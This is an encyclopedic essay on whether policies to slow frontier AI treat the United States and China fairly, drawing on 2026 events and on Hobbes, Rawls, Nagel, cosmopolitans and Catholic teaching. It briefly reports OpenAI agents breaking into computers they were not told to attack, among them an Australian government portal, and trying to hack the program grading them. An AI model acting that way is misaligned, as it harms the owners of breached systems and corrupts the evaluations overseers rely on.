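# Fairness between rival nations in policies to slow AI development

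## What slowing AI would mean, and why its fairness is disputed

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. A slowdown policy is any rule, agreement or voluntary commitment meant to delay those systems. Supporters mostly argue that AI is dangerous because it is improving faster than anyone is learning to control it. But the two countries are rivals, so any such policy also raises the question of who ends up ahead, and at whose expense.

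The clearest case so far came on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The heads of three competitors, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, endorsed it within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* The essay also asked the US government to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Beijing responded to the two requests together. A foreign ministry spokesman spoke of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In an interview with Qi for the same newspaper, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*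 (2026), the telecoms expert Ma Jihua voiced the suspicion that whoever finds it hard to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down.

AI may be dangerous, and slowing it may still benefit the country that proposes doing so. Arguing about Amodei's motives therefore settles little. The more important questions are whether a slowdown would do any good and, if so, what its terms would be.

### Would slower progress reduce the danger?

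The case for slowing AI is that its development is outpacing efforts to make it safe. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement, and *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes government oversight and the companies' own safety measures as falling behind. Amodei also points to an incident from the summer of 2026. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program grading their work. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers spend it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend. He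 says asking for a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a serious way, and so gave safety researchers little to study.

These doubts predate the essay. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* surveys a 2023 debate among people who already believed AI to be dangerous, and even they disagreed about whether a pause would help. One objection concerns compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so every company could train a much larger model as soon as it ended, and AI would advance suddenly instead of gradually. Another objection is that the developers who care most about safety would stop, while less careful ones would continue and gain ground. Nora Belrose, who argued against any pause, expected hidden laboratories to rent hardware in countries that had not joined,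 and the least cautious researchers to take jobs there. If AI would have cured diseases sooner, delay would also harm the people who have them, a concern that Amodei himself takes seriously.

The objection about stored-up chips is strongest against a short stop with a fixed end date. It is weaker against pacing, which slows how fast capabilities improve without stopping development, because there is no date when everyone restarts. Critics of pacing instead say it would do too little to make AI safe. In an essay reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so approving models one at a time would give companies official approval without making the models much safer.

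David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate and favoured a pause, concluded that the camps differed mostly in their predictions and hardly in their values. If he is right, much of the dispute about fairness depends on those predictions. It is unfair to ask a country to bear a burden that does nothing to reduce the danger, and the camps disagree about how much a slowdown would reduce it.

### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

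The first call to reach a wide public was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. It asked AI companies to pause for six months, and thousands of people signed it, including scientists and business leaders. Astral Codex Ten calls the letter a watered-down compromise. The organisers of a later debate could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Some wanted to pause only at the last moment before AI became dangerous, others wanted the pause to last until a regulator existed, and a few wanted a total stop.

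The next letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from inside the industry in July 2026. By mid-September, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it. It asked for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Leicht and Singer connect those tools with verification, which means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it, and they warn that the science of verification is young.

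After Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected efforts to slow AI, calling them a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further than pacing with a bill that month that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in late September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from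 the talks contained this.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with principles for American legislation, and OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human ability. Senior Chinese AI figures rejected calls to slow down at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. The same speakers favoured cooperation on safety. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes the status of the incident channel as unclear. As of early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about accidents but had set no joint limit on the pace of development.

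### Kinds of slowdown policy

Proposals to slow AI development differ in what they restrict, who decides and whom they bind. Much of the dispute about fairness comes from policies under which one party decides and another bears the burden.

**Restraint by one country or its companies.** Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next flagship model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continued during the delay. The delay applied only to Anthropic, which chose it and could end it at any time. A legislature can bind every developer in its country, but not developers abroad. The Sanders–Casar bill would restrict American firms and leave Chinese firms free to continue.

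Under a **mutual agreement**, governments jointly bind themselves to whatever restrictions they can agree on. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes the range Amodei has in mind, from a ban on certain dangerous uses, through shared testing and a global standards body, to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei considers a broad limit on the overall rate of progress much harder to get, because each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat. Cheating would also be hard to detect because, as The New Indian Express observes, a data centre training its own successor looks from outside exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

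An objection to pausing alone may not apply to a joint pause. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants Amodei to state whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties.

A **cap on compute** limits the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. The participants in the 2023 debate had in mind, for instance, a ban on models that took more compute to train than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, with governments monitoring high-performance chips to enforce it. A national regulator or a treaty could set such a cap. It would formally apply to every developer, but at any given moment it would stop only those who had reached it. Its effect on rival countries therefore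 depends on its design. A fixed cap at the leading country's present level would hold that country there while letting its rival catch up, whereas a rule that let each side's compute grow by the same percentage every year would keep the leader ahead.

**Longer testing before release** delays the public release of a finished model but does not restrict training. A regulator or licensed auditor decides when the model can be released, and the rule binds the developers under its authority. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count this as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. The delay may still slow a rival that never agreed to it, since Chinese developers learn from American models after release, partly through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). If American companies held each model back for an extra six months,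 Chinese companies would start learning from it roughly six months later.

**Denial of inputs to others.** The United States uses export controls, laws that forbid or restrict the sale of goods to named countries, to limit China's supply of advanced AI chips, though VOA notes that it licenses some sales. These laws bind the sellers but are meant to burden Chinese developers, who had no part in making them. In November 2026 nine other governments signed a declaration with the United States promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that China objects to closed and exclusive groupings. Amodei, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, defends denial by arguing that a large lead gives democracies the "breathing room" they need to pace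 AI development at all. His September plan combined restraint at home with denial abroad, and the Chinese replies make most sense as responses to that combination.

### Leader, follower and outside countries

The leader is the state ahead in frontier AI, currently the United States. If it slows alone, its companies lose sales and its government loses part of the economic and military edge it expects from AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that slowing his company's internal work had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But the leader can also benefit greatly from a slowdown if the policy holds its rival back to the same degree, because a treaty would then protect a lead that competition might have eroded.

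The follower is the rival close behind the leader, currently China, and that protected lead is its main fear. A freeze would keep it in second place, and denying it chips makes every model it trains more expensive. It would gain if the leader held back and it did not, but it would also gain from safer technology. Chinese officials also treat the danger as real. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* mentions a warning from the country's standards administration that AI may go beyond human control.

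Most countries build no frontier AI, but the race to develop it can still harm them. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into an Australian government data portal, among other sites. A slowdown that prevented such break-ins would help Australia, which has no frontier developer to hold back. The same slowdown could hurt poorer countries that are waiting for cheaper medicine or faster growth, as well as businesses that rely on free, downloadable models if the new rules restricted those. Kumari also worries that countries without frontier AI may have to live within systems shaped by decisions they did not make.

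### Three kinds of justice

People who call a slowdown unfair may be making different complaints. One concerns distributive justice, which is fairness in who receives the benefits and who carries the burdens. Kumari cites a White House report that puts the American share of the world's compute at 74 per cent. If every country agreed to freeze its compute at present levels, the same rule would apply to all of them, and the United States would keep its 74 per cent share. The distributive question is whether equal restraint is fair when holdings are so unequal.

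Procedural justice is fairness in how parties reach a decision, including who has a say. The state-run newspaper *China Daily*, quoted in Tom's Hardware, compared the American companies' proposed coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". This is a procedural complaint, and it would apply even if the rules suited China.

Corrective justice concerns what one party owes another for a wrong or harm already done. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models by distillation. KPBS reports that China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies distil. If the accusation is true and the practice is wrongful, the American companies may have a claim to redress, which raises the question of whether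 tighter chip controls on a whole country are a fitting remedy. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separated corrective from distributive justice and held that correction depends only on the harm, with the two parties treated as equals whatever their merits. On that view, a leader wronged by a follower can claim repair but gains no general right to stay ahead.

The common good consists of the conditions that the parties have reason to maintain together, such as computer networks free of runaway agents. What any party may claim from the others is a separate question. A slowdown could therefore serve the common good even if it divided its burdens unjustly, and one that divided them fairly could still fail to protect anything.

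## Whether rival states owe each other justice

*China Daily*'s complaint about a club whose rules were drafted in advance has moral force only if the Americans owe China fair terms. Some philosophers deny that rival states owe each other justice. Others think they do, but much less than fellow citizens do. If the first group is right, a country that objects to its share of the burden is only objecting to a bad bargain.

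Suppose the United States and China could sign a treaty that would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe for everyone on Earth. The treaty would also hold the American lead in AI constant for ten years, so China could improve its systems but not close the gap. The four main philosophical accounts of what states owe each other lead to different judgments of this treaty.

### Realism: no justice without an enforcer

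The oldest of the four comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that only a government makes justice possible. His argument applies to states as follows.

1. Rules of justice, such as keeping agreements, bind people in practice only if they can count on others to follow the same rules.
2. In any large group, only a common power that can punish violators provides this assurance.
3. No such power stands above states.
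4. States therefore owe each other no justice, and each may do what it judges necessary for its own safety.

Hobbes compared sovereigns to gladiators with their weapons and eyes fixed on one another. He thought this standoff bearable because a sovereign who guards his borders also protects his subjects' livelihoods. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel finds the link between justice and sovereignty very hard to deny. He argues that it holds even for unselfish people who sincerely want to live justly, because they would still need a central authority to settle which rules to follow and to enforce them against the few rebels who could otherwise wreck the system.

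David Hume reached a related conclusion by asking when rules of justice are useful. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he described three conditions that later writers call the circumstances of justice. Goods are scarce but not desperately so, people are only moderately generous, and the parties are strong enough to make each other feel their resentment. If some rational creatures were too weak ever to resist us, he thought, humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice. The United States and China can still hurt each other badly, so they meet the third condition today. A big enough lead in AI could change that. The follower would then depend on the leader's kindness, so it has good reason to refuse a treaty under which the gap might become decisive.

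In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume held that justice binds states as well as individuals. He thought princes must respect property and keep promises, but that their duty is weaker because states can manage without each other more easily than individuals can.

Charles Beitz made the best-known case against the Hobbesian picture in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He argued that states, unlike the individuals in Hobbes's state of nature, are very unequal in power, depend on each other, and can often rely on one another to keep agreements without a world government. Realists answer that such agreements last only while each side expects to gain from them, so what looks like justice is prudence. But many people obey domestic law only because they fear prison, and nobody concludes that these people have no duties of justice. The more serious obstacle is that neither government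 will hold back its companies if it cannot tell whether the other is doing the same, and methods for verifying AI development are still at an early stage.

Hobbes may not have been a realist in this sense. According to *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, a *Yale Law Journal* article, he thought a state that kept peace at home was unlikely to start aggressive wars abroad. He also tolerated rivalry because it protected a sovereign's subjects, a reason that fits AI badly if the race itself could kill them. People in both countries would then have the same reason to want a common power over AI that Hobbes gave individuals for wanting a state.

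### Nagel: equality only under a shared government

Nagel agrees with Hobbes about sovereignty but thinks that some duties hold everywhere. Everyone must refrain from violence, enslavement and coercion, and must rescue people from extreme danger when this requires no serious sacrifice of their own aims. Distributive justice requires more because it concerns how people's positions compare, so an inequality can be unjust even when nobody is starving. Nagel thinks these further requirements apply only within a state.

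1. It is bad luck to be born poor, but luck alone does not make an inequality unjust.
2. An inequality needs special justification when people live under a system that both coerces them and acts in their name, because they share responsibility for what the system does.
3. Sovereign states put their citizens in this position, whereas trade and existing international organisations do not.
4. People therefore owe distributive equality only to their fellow citizens.

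Nagel uses immigration law as his example. A country enforces this law against foreigners but does not make it in their name or ask them to accept it, so Nagel thinks the country owes them no explanation of why their interests counted for less. It need only respect their basic human rights. Export controls have the same structure, since a Chinese laboratory that cannot buy American chips is subject to a law that nobody asked it to accept. On Nagel's view, the laboratory has no claim to an equal chance in AI, although its staff still have claims against violence and against abandonment in an emergency.

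Critics have focused on the second premise. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), notes from a philosophy course, includes a student's doubt that being responsible for a society's rules is connected to reducing arbitrary inequality. The class also wondered whether people under a dictatorship, who have little share in making the laws, would have a weaker claim to equality than citizens of a democracy, which would be a perverse result. Nagel answers a similar question about colonial rule by saying that a government acts in its subjects' name, in a broad sense, whenever it claims authority over them and expects them to support its laws, not merely submit to force.

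The reply brings a dictator's subjects within the scope of justice, but it makes it harder to argue that justice stops at the border. An AI treaty with inspectors and penalties would also claim authority and expect support. Nagel would answer that a treaty body falls short of a state, and that cooperation for mutual benefit is not enough to create claims to equality. He concedes that global institutions invite demands for justice in how they are designed and run, and that this creates a problem for prosperous countries, which want more government at the world level without the obligations that may come with it. An American government that wanted inspectors in Chinese data centres would face the same problem.

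### Rawls: equal peoples, unequal wealth

John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped most of the later debate, thought that societies owe each other more than a humanitarian minimum but less than equality of wealth. Within a single society, he defended the difference principle, which holds that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off, but he did not extend it to the world. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued from an imagined meeting behind a veil of ignorance, which hides from the participants any facts that would let them favour their own side.

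1. Principles are fair if free and equal parties would choose them behind such a veil.
2. Between societies, the parties represent peoples. They do not know the size of their territory or population, their relative strength, their natural resources or how far their economy has developed.
3. No people would agree in advance that benefits to another people could outweigh hardships to itself, so the parties would reject any rule of maximising total welfare and insist on equality among peoples.
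4. They would choose familiar principles, including independence, keeping treaties, non-intervention, war only in self-defence and respect for human rights.
5. They would also accept a duty to help societies whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government. That duty ends once such a government is in place, whatever differences in wealth remain.

Rawls defended the cut-off by imagining two countries that start equally rich. One saves and industrialises while the other prefers a more leisurely life, and decades later the first is twice as wealthy. He thought it unacceptable to tax the first for the second's benefit. The example works because the poorer country chose its path. An American could make the same argument about a lead in AI that American companies paid for, but China has chosen to compete, and American law restricts its access to chips. China can object to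 that restriction without asking for a share of what American companies earned.

Thomas Pogge, a former student of Rawls, objected that the book abandons the reasoning of the domestic theory. Pogge's *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* points out that the parties represent peoples, whereas in the domestic theory they represent persons, and that only liberal or "decent" societies get a representative. China's place therefore depends on how the theory should treat undemocratic regimes. If nobody deserves to be born to poor parents, it is hard to see why being born in a poor country should matter less. Rawls had already argued in the book that a society's wealth depends mostly on its political culture and institutions, and that giving money to a badly governed country would not fix the injustice there. He held that somebody must take responsibility for a territory and its population,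 and he gave that task to each people's own government.

A more important difficulty for rivals is that Rawls chose to write about peoples because he thought they differ from states as diplomats usually picture them. A people limits its aims to what it could fairly ask of others, and grants them the respect it wants for itself. A state preoccupied with power may want, among other things, to increase its "relative economic strength". Much of the official talk about AI in Washington and Beijing fits the second description. Rawls's principles may still apply to how the two governments should treat each other, but his confidence that peoples would keep fair terms does not extend to governments that mainly want to be ahead.

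### Cosmopolitanism: justifying institutions to each person

Cosmopolitans extend Rawls's theory of domestic justice across borders. Beitz did so by stressing economic interdependence, and Pogge by stressing the harm that international rules do to the poor. Their common argument can be put in four steps.

1. Every person matters equally, and the country of a person's birth is as arbitrary as the wealth of their parents.
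2. Institutions that deeply shape people's prospects need a justification that each affected person could accept.
3. Global institutions shape prospects in this way. Pogge's examples include the international rules that let whoever governs a country sell its resources and borrow in its name.
4. Global institutions therefore need a justification to every person, and inequalities between countries must meet much the same standard as inequalities within them.

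Nagel objects to the second step. He says that deeply affecting someone's life is not enough unless the institution also acts in that person's name. He admits that this view is very convenient for people in rich countries, but he thinks that does not make it false. In *Egalitarian challenges to global egalitarianism*, Barry and Valentini examine seven supposed differences between the domestic and global cases, each meant to show that equality is owed only within a state. They find none of them conclusive, alone or together. This answers objections to global equality but does not prove that anyone owes it.

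The foundation of duties of equality matters in practice between rivals. If these duties come from interdependence, the United States could shed some of its duties to Chinese citizens by cutting trade with China, and export controls would partly erase the obligations they might violate. In "Cosmopolitan Ideals and National Sentiment" (1983), Beitz later replaced interdependence with the moral capacities that all human beings share, and a state cannot end duties based on those capacities by closing its border.

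### The treaty with a ten-year lead

A realist would advise China to sign if it expected to be safer under the treaty than outside it, weighing the lower risk of catastrophe against the greater danger from a stronger rival. The realist might well advise China to refuse, because ten years is a long time in AI development when AI helps build its own successors, and China could put little trust in a promise to let it catch up in year eleven if nobody could then enforce it. If China signed and regretted it, the realist would consider signing a mistake but would see no injustice.

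For Nagel, China has no claim to an equal position in AI, so the lead is not in itself unjust. But under his minimal morality, states may insist on being left alone only if they do not harm others. If building AI recklessly exposes the whole world to a serious risk of death, both countries ought to stop whether or not they receive anything in return. The United States would then be asking for a ten-year lead in exchange for giving up something it had no right to do, and China could be guilty of the same thing if it demanded something in return for stopping. The strength of this argument depends on how large the risk is and whether imposing it counts as harm, since every country imposes some risks on its neighbours.

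Representatives of peoples behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would not know whether they spoke for the leader, the follower or one of nearly two hundred other countries. They would care about security, independence and what Rawls calls a people's proper self-respect, its wish for recognition as an equal. Halving the risk of catastrophe serves everyone's security. Whether the lead threatens independence depends on what it lets the leader do. The representatives could accept a lead that meant better software and higher profits, because Rawls allows inequalities in cooperative institutions that serve shared ends. They would refuse a lead that let the leader disable the follower's nuclear forces, unless the treaty ruled that out, since any of them might represent the follower. They would also want both governments to have drafted the terms, and would ask whether a treaty without the lead could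 reduce the risk just as much.

**Representatives of persons** would not know their nationality. If they applied the difference principle globally, they would judge the same treaty by how it changed the prospects of the worst-placed group. As Nagel explains, the principle compares the life prospects of whole groups in advance rather than how each individual's life turns out, so the representatives can count a lower risk of catastrophe as an improvement in everyone's prospects.

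A rough calculation shows how much a group might give up for that improvement. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe without the treaty, count a catastrophe as losing everything, and let *L* be the share of their other prospects that members of the group lose because of the fixed lead. Without the treaty they can expect a fraction 1 − *p* of what a safe future would have given them. With it they can expect (1 − *p*/2)(1 − *L*). The treaty leaves them better off if

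*L* < *p* / (2 − *p*).

If the risk is 10 per cent, Chinese citizens gain so long as the lead reduces their prospects by less than about 5 per cent. That limit falls to about 1 per cent if the risk is 2 per cent, and rises to about 11 per cent if the risk is 20 per cent. So people who agree about justice may disagree about the treaty because they disagree about the danger, much as Manheim found in the 2023 debate about a pause. The formula leaves out future generations, whose existence a catastrophe could prevent, and anyone who counts them would accept a larger loss.

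But Chinese citizens may not be the worst-off group. Nearly four in five people live in neither country, and many of them are much poorer than the average Chinese citizen. Their representatives would welcome the lower risk and might care little which of two distant powers was ahead. They would care a great deal whether the treaty delayed cheap medicine and whether the leading country could charge whatever it liked for access to AI.

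The two meetings could therefore reach opposite decisions. Persons might accept a treaty that left China militarily at America's mercy, provided it protected basic rights and saved enough lives, but peoples would reject it. Peoples could accept a treaty that respected every government's standing but gave the poorest no benefit beyond the lower risk, while persons would insist on any workable alternative that did more for the poor.

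Both meetings would have to decide what it means for the lead to be necessary. The treaty might work only if one side stays ahead, for example because the leader needs spare capacity to study the most dangerous systems, and the follower could accept that reason. Or the treaty might work just as well without the lead, but the leader refuses to sign without it. G. A. Cohen raised this problem for Rawls's domestic theory. Talented people who refuse to work hard without high pay make the resulting inequality necessary by their own choice, so they cannot cite its necessity to justify it. A follower might still be wise to sign a treaty that grants the lead, but the leader could not call the terms fair just because it would have rejected any others.

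### Duties that arise from a shared danger

States may plausibly owe each other more than a humanitarian minimum but less than full equality. In *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* ("No justice outside the state?"), a reply to Nagel, Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel (2006) distinguish a strong from a weak version of his position. The strong version says that only humanitarian duties apply without a state. The weak version says that only the demand for equality requires a state, which leaves room for other demands between countries. Cohen and Sabel argue that such demands can arise when people depend on each other or when an international body makes rules with serious consequences. The people affected can then demand that the rule-makers hear them, take account of their interests and give them reasons, even if nobody owes them an equal share. Mathias Risse also takes a middle position in *On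 Global Justice* (2012), arguing that different relationships, such as sharing a state, a trading system or the Earth itself, give rise to different principles of justice.

AI risk looks like a relationship of this kind. The United States and China each add to the danger that the other's citizens face, neither can remove it alone, and any rule that reduced it would restrict both. This gives each a claim to a say in the rule and to reasons for the share of the burden it carries. It does not entitle China to half the world's AI chips, or anyone to equal wealth. By contrast, two strangers in the path of the same asteroid share a danger that neither created, and it is hard to see why that should give either a claim beyond ordinary help.

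Nagel could accept the part of this argument that concerns harm and reject the rest. On his view, a state must stop endangering foreigners but need not give them a say in its laws. That answer is weak because stopping is a matter of degree. Someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable and how much each country must cut back to reach that level, and if the leader decided alone, it would be judging its own case.

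The strength of these claims depends partly on which institutions already exist. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a Council of Europe inventory that lists 166 AI governance initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, against 154 by national authorities. Many were recommendations or principles without legal force, and no single institution had become the main global regulator. Tallberg and colleagues described scholarship on the subject as "mainly descriptive or policy-oriented" and proposed that philosophers ask how global AI governance could meet standards of democracy and justice. Their proposal covers both how rules are made and what effects they have, so it includes the Chinese complaint about being left out and the complaint that compute is unequally distributed.

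The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 has no power to set limits, so it creates few new duties under Cohen and Sabel's institutional test. A joint body that capped both countries' compute would create many more. It would have to answer to people in other countries too, because the cap would affect when they got new medicines and what they paid for AI.

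## The common good among nations

If Cohen and Sabel are right, a shared danger gives each rival claims against the other. The common good tradition, which goes back to Aristotle, starts instead from what people have reason to look after together. Politicians use "the common good" for almost anything they favour, so the term needs an exact meaning before it can help anyone judge an AI slowdown.

### The common good and three ideas close to it

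In *The Common Good*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hussain and Kohn (2024) define the common good as the facilities that members of a community provide for one another because they owe it to each other to care for certain shared interests. "Facilities" here includes roads and parks, but also courts, civil liberties and clean air. A family home is a simple example because everyone in the family has an interest in shelter, the house serves that interest, and being a family obliges them all to look after it.

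A world free of AI catastrophe, in which nobody loses control of a very powerful AI system or uses one for mass killing, may not qualify as a common good in this sense. Everyone has an interest in staying alive, and safety research, inspections and a hotline for accidents would be the facilities that serve that interest. But a common good also needs a bond that obliges people to maintain it, and it is doubtful that Americans and Chinese have one, since they are neither a family nor fellow citizens.

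Total welfare is the sum of how well everyone's life goes, whether or not they belong to the same community. A plan that prevented an AI catastrophe might therefore produce very high total welfare even if it ruined one country. Suppose the plan gave each of 190 countries one unit of welfare and reduced one other country's welfare by 100 units. The total would rise by 90, so someone who cared only about total welfare would approve, but someone who cared about the common good would object that the ruined country is also a member of the community.

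The national interest is the good of one country's people. The common good among nations requires more than the interests they share. The United States and China both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but each government might most prefer a safe world in which its rival was also crippled. This shared interest gives neither government a reason to care whether the other can accept the arrangement for avoiding catastrophe.

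Economists call something a public good if nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's use does not diminish it. Freedom from AI catastrophe is a public good. If the United States and China prevent a disaster, a farmer in Kenya is safer even though she contributed nothing, and her safety takes nothing from anyone else's. Countries are tempted to free-ride on public goods because they benefit whether or not they contribute. Suppose a country that holds back its AI development loses 3 units but makes itself and its rival 2 units safer each. If both hold back, each gains 4 and loses 3, for a net gain of 1. If only one does, it ends up 1 unit worse off while the other gains 2 and loses nothing, so each would rather leave the restraint to its rival.

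This explains why a good may not be provided, but not who ought to provide it or on what terms. A country with a decisive lead in AI could dominate all the others and stop them from building dangerous systems. The dominated countries would then enjoy a public good, but few people would call their subjection a common good. The common good also includes things that are not public goods. Hussain and Kohn mention support for universities, and access to a safe AI model could be another example, since the model's owner can deny it to anyone.

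### Aristotle, Aquinas and Finnis

In the *Politics*, Aristotle called a government sound if it ruled for the common advantage and corrupt if it ruled for the advantage of the rulers. He would probably have doubted that the United States and China have a common good in the full sense. He noted that the Etruscans and Carthaginians had agreements on trade and mutual defence, but nobody thought they formed one city. They shared no public offices, and neither people cared what the other was like as long as it kept the agreements. Fellow citizens wish each other well and share a way of life, which for Aristotle included common meals and schooling. An AI treaty would put the United States and China in roughly the same position as the Etruscans and Carthaginians. Both would benefit from avoiding catastrophe, but they would still not be a community.

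In the *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas defined a law as a rule of reason for the common good, made and announced by whoever has care of the community. He held that the common good differs from one person's good in kind as well as in size, so adding up private benefits cannot produce it.

Aquinas argued that a judge is right to want a thief executed, because the judge looks after the whole community, and that the thief's wife is right to want her husband to live, because she looks after their family. Two governments may likewise both be right to defend their own people's interests. But Aquinas thought the wife must also respect the common good that the judge protects, and no authority over the United States and China has the judge's role. A world free of AI catastrophe could be a common good in Aquinas's sense, but the two governments would have to create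 or share the office that makes law for it.

The legal philosopher John Finnis defined a community's common good in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) as the conditions that enable its members to attain for themselves the reasonable objectives for which they have reason to collaborate. This definition suits rivals best because members can collaborate by leaving each other alone, and they can want quite different things. A world free of AI catastrophe is clearly a common good in this sense, because Americans and Chinese need it for almost anything else they want to do. Finnis also thought that a state could not claim to be a complete community if its people's good depended on cooperation beyond its borders.

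He rejected the idea of total welfare. He argued that life, knowledge and friendship are good in different ways, so adding them up makes no more sense than adding the size of a page, the number six and the mass of a book.

Objectives can conflict, which is a difficulty for Finnis. If the United States wants to stay ahead and China wants to draw level, no set of conditions lets both succeed. He could answer that only reasonable objectives count. But then someone has to show that wanting to stay ahead is unreasonable, and a government that fears its rival will not find that obvious.

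### From one community to all nations

Pope John XXIII extended the idea of the common good to all nations in *Pacem in Terris* ("Peace on Earth"), an encyclical, or formal letter of teaching, published in 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. He wrote that governments exist only to secure the common good and that every citizen has a right to share in it (paragraph 54). But he argued that separate states could no longer secure it alone. Their leaders had failed to solve the problem of world security, however often they met, because they were legal equals and none had enough power to back up a solution (paragraph 134).

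*Pacem in terris* concluded that the world needed a public authority able to act everywhere. Paragraph 138 added that nations must create it by common consent, since people would fear that a body imposed by the strongest nations served only them. Consent matters just as much for an AI treaty with inspectors.

In paragraph 88 of *Pacem in Terris*, John XXIII also held that a lead in science gives a nation no right to dominate others and obliges it to contribute more to shared progress. He asked countries to reduce their arms stockpiles "equally and simultaneously", with an effective method of control. Cutting together protects each side from the danger of disarming first, but if both halve their stockpiles, the side that had more still has more.

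The Second Vatican Council, an assembly of the world's Catholic bishops, defined the common good in *Gaudium et Spes* (1965) as the social conditions that let people, in groups or individually, reach their fulfilment more fully and easily. Popes still use this definition. The council said the common good was becoming universal because people everywhere increasingly depended on each other, and that it therefore brought duties towards the whole human race.

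By the bishops' reasoning, nations share the bond that Aristotle found missing between cities. Cutting trade would not break that bond, because even if the United States stopped selling chips to China, a Chinese AI accident could still spread beyond China.

### Leo XIV's encyclical on AI

Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, and the Holy See released it ten days later (Catholic World Report, *Full Text of Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026). In paragraphs 7 and 8, Leo XIV (2026) contrasts two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, people with one language and one technology build a tower to make a name for themselves, and end up scattered. In Jerusalem, Nehemiah gives each family a section of the ruined city wall to rebuild.

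The second chapter of the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) sets out the principles. In paragraph 60, Leo repeats the Council's definition and adds that the common good is neither the sum of individual benefits nor the overlap of particular interests. In paragraph 64, he applies the idea to nations, asking for more effective international institutions to protect the global common good. He says that promoting this good can never be separated from respect for each people's right to exist and keep its identity, and he calls any plan to subjugate a nation "gravely immoral".

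The universal destination of goods is the Catholic doctrine that God gave the earth's goods to everyone, so private property is legitimate but must serve all. In paragraph 67 Leo extends this doctrine to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, infrastructure and data, and objects when a few owners hold these without sharing them adequately. On this view an AI company can own its models, but ownership alone does not justify refusing to share them. China could use the principle to claim access to American technology, and poorer countries could use it to claim access to China's.

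Subsidiarity means that higher authorities should not take over what smaller communities can do for themselves. Leo adds in paragraph 70 that people should take part in decisions instead of having them presented as already settled. He argues in paragraph 71 that the highest level in the digital world is the large companies that control access and data, rather than the state, and in paragraph 72 he rejects leaving the rules to a handful of actors. The same objection would therefore apply to a slowdown agreed privately by a few AI companies as to a race run by them.

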